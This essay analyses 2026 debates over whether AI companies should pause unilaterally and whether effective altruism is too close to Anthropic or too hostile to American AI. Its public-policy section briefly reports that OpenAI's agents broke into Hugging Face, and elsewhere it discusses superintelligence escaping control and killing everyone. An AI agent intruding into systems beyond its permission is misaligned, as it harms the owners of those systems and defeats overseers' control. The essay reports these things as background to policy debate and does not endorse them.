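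Decker, who sided with Alexander, argued that companies also need a lead and some market power to afford expensive ways of reducing risk, such as monitoring their models closely during training and delaying when something looks dangerous. If the leaders paused, Decker argued, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. CA23 also lists benefits of Anthropic's position that do not depend on a final pause. Commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

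Decker also wrote that AI would have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. If he is right, a company that lost a month of its lead now would have time to regain it before it mattered. But its researchers would have spent that month studying systems far weaker than the dangerous ones.

Another objection is that a company can widen its lead only by making AI more capable, which brings the danger closer. Mowshowitz wrote that advancing capabilities "burns timeline". If a careful company finds a method worth six months of progress and its rivals copy it three months later, the company loses its extra lead and everyone loses most of six months in which to prepare. Alexander had made the same complaint in 2023, after OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and Plan C depends on the next lead lasting longer than DeepMind's did.

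### What a resignation achieves

Mowshowitz thought it obvious that people who quit the major AI companies and raise the alarm have an effect. Coxon got a hearing quickly, testifying at City Hall within weeks of leaving. But a city council cannot arrange a global pause, and nobody knows how much his testimony changed the chance of one. Amodei's essay came out soon after Coxon left, but the timing alone does not show that the resignation prompted it.

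Alexander thought SURA would hurt even the chance of a global pause. Earlier in the year he had given one possible reason, telling Rob Bensinger that without safety-minded people in the companies, no leading executive would be warning politicians. A researcher who resigns is easier to believe, since listeners may wonder why an executive so worried about AI is still building it. But the researcher may get only one chance to be heard, while an executive who stays can repeat the warning for years.

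Mowshowitz's most useful reply was that someone deciding whether to resign is deciding only for themselves. Plan C would collapse, as Alexander feared, if everyone who worried about alignment left the leading companies. But Mowshowitz wasn't sure whether a few more departures would help or harm Plan C, and he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help it on balance. For example, managers who see respected colleagues leave may give the rest of the alignment team more of what it asks for.

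In the illustrative model, a small act that takes something off the chance of survival without a pause has to add a little more than twice as much to the chance of a pause, because

(1 − q) ÷ (a − c) = 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25

If the act does no harm to Plan C, any increase is enough. The answer probably differs from job to job, which is a good reason to reject SURA's advice that everyone should quit. A careful company may lose some of its lead when a researcher who makes models more capable leaves, but the whole field may also slow down a little. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company loses the work that Plan C is meant to make time for.

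Mowshowitz also argued that the world can pursue both plans even if some people and groups work on only one. This is a good defence of campaigning only for a global pause, but a weaker defence of telling alignment researchers to resign, since that takes people away from the other plan.

Some people would quit whatever the estimated risk. Deontologists believe some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, and Alexander listed the belief that racing is such an act among the possible grounds for SURA. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but he agreed that building something that might kill everyone seems wrong in itself, and thought anyone who does it needs a very good reason. The model above doesn't address this objection, because it counts only survival. But estimates still matter to a deontologist. Driving also puts strangers at some risk, so a rule against endangering people needs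 a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Amodei has given a 25% chance of disaster, and almost any version of the rule would forbid the work at that level of risk.

### A pause with a way back

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked a version of a unilateral pause that few people should defend. Irving (2026) described a better version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the staff involved to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If its pause did not lead others to pause, it would resume training.

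The company would define the pause itself. Irving thinks this is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, because the company can fit the rules to its own teams and disrupt less of its other work. The company would offer to revise the definition with other companies and governments, so that their pauses gradually became compatible.

Irving's proposal avoids Alexander's main objection, because the company has a plan for what to do if the race goes on. Irving says Alexander admits, deep into his essay, that he is arguing against the cruder version. The pause also sacrifices less than it seems to. Plan C already has the careful company use its lead for alignment research, and Irving would have it use some of that lead early. The loss is the difference in value between a month of research on today's models and a month on the far more capable models that Plan C would wait for.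 If a month on the later models raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, and the early month is half as useful, the pause lowers that chance by two and a half points. In the illustrative model, it would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a global pause by a little over five points, instead of ten.

A company with a lead of less than a month could not pause for a month without falling behind. It could pause for a week or two, but its rivals might not notice and would have little time to respond.

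Irving also argues that, in practice, companies would not promise to stop if others do any more readily than they would simply stop, even though game theory seems to favour the promise because it binds a company only if the others stop too. To keep the promise, the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. If a rival announced a pause but went on running small experiments and building data centres, for example, the first company's managers could argue for months about whether their condition had been met. An order to stop all large training runs on Monday would be easier to carry out.

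He is right about starting a pause, but his plan has the same difficulty at the end, when the company must decide whether enough competitors have followed. Managers who would have found reasons not to start may then find reasons to resume. Still, by then rivals can respond to an actual pause rather than a promise.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can stop training for a while on its own terms. It was a poor test of whether others would follow, because Amodei disclosed it in an essay arguing against pausing.

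### If every company reasoned this way

Vitalik Buterin, an EA-adjacent doner who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had admired Alexander since his teens and used Alexander's old essays against him. In one of them, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander had distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, which work better for those who are right. He had urged people to prefer asymmetric weapons even when they were sure of their cause.

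Buterin thinks Plan C goes against everything in that essay. He compares the plan to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate. He grants that Alexander's plan is far more thoughtful in tone, but thinks the reasoning is the same: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He suspects that AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He sympathizes with Chinese and other developers who release their models' weights, and dislikes hearing them called "distillation attackers", a term for those who train their models on the outputs of someone else's. He has only medium confidence in all of this, and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

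The objection is strong against the reasoning behind Plan C, because any developer can use that reasoning. If five companies race because each believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong, and each makes the others hurry. Anthropic's founders reasoned this way about OpenAI in 2021, and OpenAI's founders had also started out worried about safety.

It is less accurate as a description of the plan. A company that races and then stops to do alignment research differs from one that races to dominate, if it does stop. Anthropic's record on stopping is mixed, since it dropped its promise to halt but later delayed training without having promised to.

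Alexander answered that he favoured bargaining and had said so repeatedly. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves. But if people try as hard as they can to reach an agreement and fail, he wrote, it does not follow that they should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". This fairly answers the charge that he had given up on cooperation, but it doesn't address the fact that Plan C puts the race before the bargain. A company trying to widen its lead will find it harder to persuade a rival to stop.

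### Which comparison fits

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander compared the careful companies to the better side in several other conflicts. He thinks American party politics is vicious but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons but would not want one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. He hates Twitter but thinks that if honest people left, worse ones would dominate public debate.

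Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought these comparisons left out what made the AI race different. Pace offered four of his own:

- Drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. If the government breaks up the cartels' plot, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too?
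- A country learns that a rival is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power. Another country starts doing the same in order to get there first. Should the first country reward it for that?
- A social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they intend to make safe once everyone has joined. Should a decent person join them?
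- A company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and its own staff are more upstanding and slightly more careful. Should an employee stay?

In Alexander's examples, the better side's victory is safe, which is an important difference from AI. A Democratic or Ukrainian victory does not carry a large risk of killing everyone, but a careful company's superintelligence might. Nuclear weapons are his closest example, but a country can own them for decades without firing one, whereas superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as someone runs it.

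Pace's first two examples each include a government strong enough to stop both groups, but Alexander was asking what to do if no such power exists or none will act. The other two examples don't need one, but they make the answer too easy, because the careful group's product is almost as deadly as its rival's. The choice is harder if the careful group's product is much less deadly. Suppose that a careless company's superintelligence has a 60% chance of killing everyone and a careful company's has a 30% chance. If the careful company stays in the race and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 45%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds 15 percentage points to each risk, the average goes back up to 60%, the same as if the careful company had dropped out.

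As in Grace's simple games of 2022, the answer depends on how much one more competitor adds to the danger. None of the comparisons settles that, but Pace's draw attention to the risk the careful company is taking with other people's lives.

### National laws and public alarm

SURA also applies to countries, where Alexander worries about China. If the United States restricted its own companies while China's companies continued, American developers would lose the lead that Plan C relies on, and the United States would have less room to pause later. But a country that has already restrained its own industry may more easily persuade others that it is serious about a treaty. In the model, such a law lowers the chance of survival if there is no global pause, but makes a global pause more likely. A law that took effect only when other countries passed similar ones would avoid most of the downside.

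Ten days after Alexander's essay, Katja Grace listed some disagreements with people around her. She had noticed that sophisticated people worried a great deal about regulating AI too much or in slightly the wrong way. She thought the harm from too much regulation was tiny compared with the harm from too little. She added that bad rules would often slow AI down by accident, which she counted as the same kind of mistake as regulating too much.

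Grace's argument is strong when a rule applies to every leading developer. An unnecessary delay would then mostly postpone AI's benefits by a few years, which is serious for people who die in the meantime but far less harmful than extinction. Her argument is weaker for a law that slows only one country, because an unnecessary delay there might let someone more reckless take the lead. Her comparison leaves out that risk, and Alexander's objection to stopping alone depends on it.

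She also thought people were too afraid of involving the public. She wrote that some of them see the public as "a wild and crazy god one could awaken", which might do anything. This fear is hard to reconcile with support for Plan A, since Alexander himself says a global pause needs mass awareness.

One danger is that the public will split along party lines, as Elmore had feared in 2023. In a post on 13 September that Byrne quotes, Yudkowsky begged anyone with political capital to use it to make survival a bipartisan cause. He thought AI risk could become an issue for Democrats alone. The Trump administration had begun attacking effective altruism by name that month. A treaty would have to outlast changes of government, so if campaigners lose either party's support, they may not get the global pause that Alexander and most of his critics say they want.

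## Two opposite accusations about the movement's role

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, and within days the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Trump administration officials blamed effective altruism and accused it of campaigning against American AI. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, Connor Williams accused the movement of being too close to the AI companies to stop them. Both accusations are based largely on the same grants, jobs and friendships.

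### What the administration said

In mid-September the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called organisations linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that the regulation they wanted would handicap the United States in global competition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The posts were part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, which Gold (2026) covered in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

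A memo by a Trump political adviser who did not work in the White House then circulated there, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called his family's connections "the Anthropic knot". His sister Daniela is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy.

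Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, made a similar argument in The Free Press. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called the movement "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.

Most of this criticism concerned what effective altruists value, and some of it was distorted. Under the movement's principle of impartiality, foreigners count as much as citizens, not more. Some effective altruists work on shrimp welfare, but that doesn't affect whether an AI system can escape human control. The claim about competition with China is more serious, but it applies only to a slowdown by American companies alone, and Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown.

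The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began. Coxon's resignation and the company heads' warnings came in the same weeks, so nobody can tell how much the attacks contributed to the growth.

### The *Stanford Review*'s evidence

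The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published a much more detailed accusation on 29 October. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang traces both nonprofits to effective altruism through their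 leaders' careers and their donors.

| What Wang documents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at the EA-linked Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. | Whether anyone in the movement asked Guidelight to support the letter |
| Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. | What this has to do with 2026, since FTX collapsed before Hedley's time as a director |
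| Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave to a political committee whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic mainly funds. | Whether Adler and Anthropic acted together or simply favoured the same candidates |
| Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's. | Whether the money affected the bills. Companies cannot legally give to candidates themselves, so such totals count employees and political committees. |
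| Encode's declared supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. | Whether any grant paid for work on the letter |

These connections show that people with a history in effective altruism helped organise the letter, and that donors close to the movement support one of the groups involved. They don't show that a funder directed the campaign or that anyone planned it before the break-in. Wang also says a "fellow effective altruist" created Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute. The institute promotes technological progress, so it would be an odd place to train for a campaign to slow technology down.

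Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu's staff may have started before the break-in. PauseAI had openly prepared for a crisis, but that is different from manufacturing one. OpenAI's agents caused the crisis, and nobody has suggested that effective altruists arranged the break-in.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked on building AGI, made a similar allegation about Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before joining OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that a network of allies helped publicise the resignation. If so, the popular story of a programmer who suddenly took fright is wrong. But Coxon may still have learned something alarming at those companies, and Goertzel accepts that his fear seems heartfelt. Goertzel also retells an account that Coxon left two months before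 his Anthropic shares vested.

Two other facts are evidence against a tightly run campaign. Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who compete with Anthropic and with each other, also called for a slowdown that September. And people in the supposed network criticized one another throughout the autumn. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, published his essay on the danger of utilitarians at AI companies on the day Coxon resigned. In October, after a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

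### The movement's replies

Abi Olvera answered that critics were judging effective altruism by a loud minority who think AI will probably wipe out humanity. The rest of the movement, Olvera wrote, "looks nothing like the headlines". The charities it recommends have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children. It was the first large funder of the American campaign to build more housing, paid for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, and supports testing sewage for new diseases. It also backed bans on the pesticides that people in poor farming countries most often use to kill themselves. In Sri Lanka, such bans cut suicides by about 70%.

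Even within AI safety, most people Olvera knows work on narrower problems, such as computer chips, cybersecurity and the enforcement of export controls. She thinks much of what Coefficient Giving funds in AI is this kind of work.

Her reply is strong against the claim that the movement exists to spread fear of AI, but weaker against the claim that it favours a slowdown, since a person can want one without expecting doom. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25%, which would not put them in Olvera's loud minority, but which many people would consider ample reason to slow down.

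An EA Forum post, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It also describes a growing sense among the most prominent organisations and individuals that making AGI go well is practically all that matters. The post could be right about the most influential people even if Olvera is right about most members and most of the money.

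Peter Singer defended the movement in the newsletter article that Jamil posted in October. He wrote that he was "not an AI doomer" and that AI could go well. He also argued that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the break-ins by OpenAI's agents had proved them right. But he credited effective altruists with inspiring the company leaders who called for a slower pace. The administration alleged a similar influence, but Singer thinks it was good and came from argument.

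Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, treated the attacks as publicity. He told AFP, in the report eNCA carried, that "people are curious to learn about us now", and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October.

### The charge of being too close

Williams thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants "humanists" to lead the opposition instead. In September, Émile Torres (2026), the critic of longtermism, had gone further in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicting that its share offering would send billions of dollars to the movement. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the movement gives Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding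 wealth.

This charge is older than the administration's. In October 2023 *Politico* reported on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post about that report on the blog Naked Capitalism, concluded that the network was producing policies that favoured Silicon Valley. Three years later, the administration accused much the same circle of trying to hold Silicon Valley back.

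The ties are easy to document. They include the 2017 grant to OpenAI, the early investments in Anthropic, and the moves of senior staff. Karnofsky moved to Anthropic in January 2025, and Joe Carlsmith followed that November after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he had led the team that studied how much was at stake in work on transformative AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. Checking with an employer is normal, but it gives the employer a chance to influence what people say.

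No public count exists of the effective altruists among Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or of those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's leaders deny that it is an EA company. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and works on Claude's character, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has repeatedly said he is not a member of the movement, though AFP describes him as a key figure in its early days. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that as doctoral students he and Dario Amodei spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

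The leaders had good reasons to keep their distance from the movement. Bankman-Fried's fraud had damaged its name, and by September 2026 that name was a political liability for a company about to sell shares. But Daniela Amodei made her statement a year before the administration's attacks, so the attacks cannot explain it. Her denial also doesn't address Williams's argument, which depends on whether the company and the movement share people and money, not on what she calls herself.

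### What the share offering may add

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. The table shows the value of the main charitable commitments at that price, using figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The middle two rows are rough because they depend on an outside estimate of how many shares employees have pledged.

| Source of money | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
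| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put in the shares but has given no timetable for spending. |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for newer staff. |
| Seven co-founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and some shares may stay locked up for a year. |

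The total is about $248 billion. By 4 December the shares were roughly 45% above the offer price, which would raise every figure by the same proportion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Torres assumes that much of this will reach effective altruism, but most of the recipients have not been chosen. Anthropic's gifts so far do not look like ones the movement would make. It pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. One co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a children's savings scheme.

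Employees are more likely to give to EA-linked charities, and even a small share of their money would transform the movement. A tenth of the employees' pledges and matching gifts would give these charities about $6.6 billion, while Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work. Charities that have no position on AI are also preparing for more money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animals, but that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

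The movement as a whole may therefore soon have a stake in Anthropic's share price. Suppose that a pause cut the price by 20%, and that the company and its staff would otherwise have kept every pledge. Charities would lose about $50 billion. At $5,500 for each child's life saved by bednets, that would come to

$50 billion ÷ $5,500 ≈ 9 million lives

which is about 0.11% of the eight billion people alive. So even if donors could spend it all that well, an effective altruist who compared the two losses consistently should accept the pause if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about a ninth of a percentage point. By the movement's own reasoning, the donations are a poor argument against a pause.

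They could still affect people's judgement. Nobody can measure how much a pause would reduce the risk, so someone whose charity depends on Anthropic's success can settle on a lower estimate without being dishonest or even noticing.

### Have the ties changed anyone's position?

Some of the people with the largest financial ties have called for restraint. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors. Tallinn signed the 2023 pause letter, and on the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz urged it to slow down. Tallinn figures in both accusations against the movement, because he invested in Anthropic and his Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode.

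Karnofsky is the person whose position most plausibly moved towards that of his employer, Anthropic. In 2023 he wanted the world to pause, and by 2026 he was defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to halt. But even in 2023 he declined to campaign for a pause, though he was already married to Anthropic's president. His reason for growing more doubtful was governments' lack of interest, which outsiders can check.

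Other cases are no clearer. Matthew Barnett warned about the dangers of a long pause before he founded a company that profits from automation. While working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger told readers to put less weight on his own earlier argument for its safety policy. Coxon warned of the dangers after leaving, but had been alarmed all along if Goertzel is right.

This consistency does not rule out influence by the companies. People tend to take jobs that suit opinions they already hold, and those who become more cautious about criticising an employer leave no record of what they would have said. No one appears to have run a proper test, which would compare people who joined an AI company with similar people who turned down an offer, and ask both groups for their views on a pause before the decision and several years after it.

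A company can also hire people who fear AI without adopting the policy they prefer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing for investors as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He reports that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Because most companies try to sound normal to investors, the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, but better evidence of what the company intends to do.

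The movement's main funder has taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's personal connections to OpenAI when it made the 2017 grant. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. They have not named the nonprofit. The transfer addresses private gain, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

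Grants to critics of the companies are a more direct test, with mixed results. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, whose leaders have been among the industry's harshest critics. But it would not fund PauseAI US, for what Holly Elmore called "political reasons". The refusal fits Williams's theory that donors will not fund a fight with companies they are close to, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that protests would backfire. Several effective altruists with no shares in any AI company also held that belief.

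Better evidence may come starting in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will first be free to give away most of their shares. Williams's argument will be much harder to defend if some of them fund campaigns to stop their own company from building superintelligence. If none do, people will still disagree about whether the reason was loyalty, money or honest doubt.
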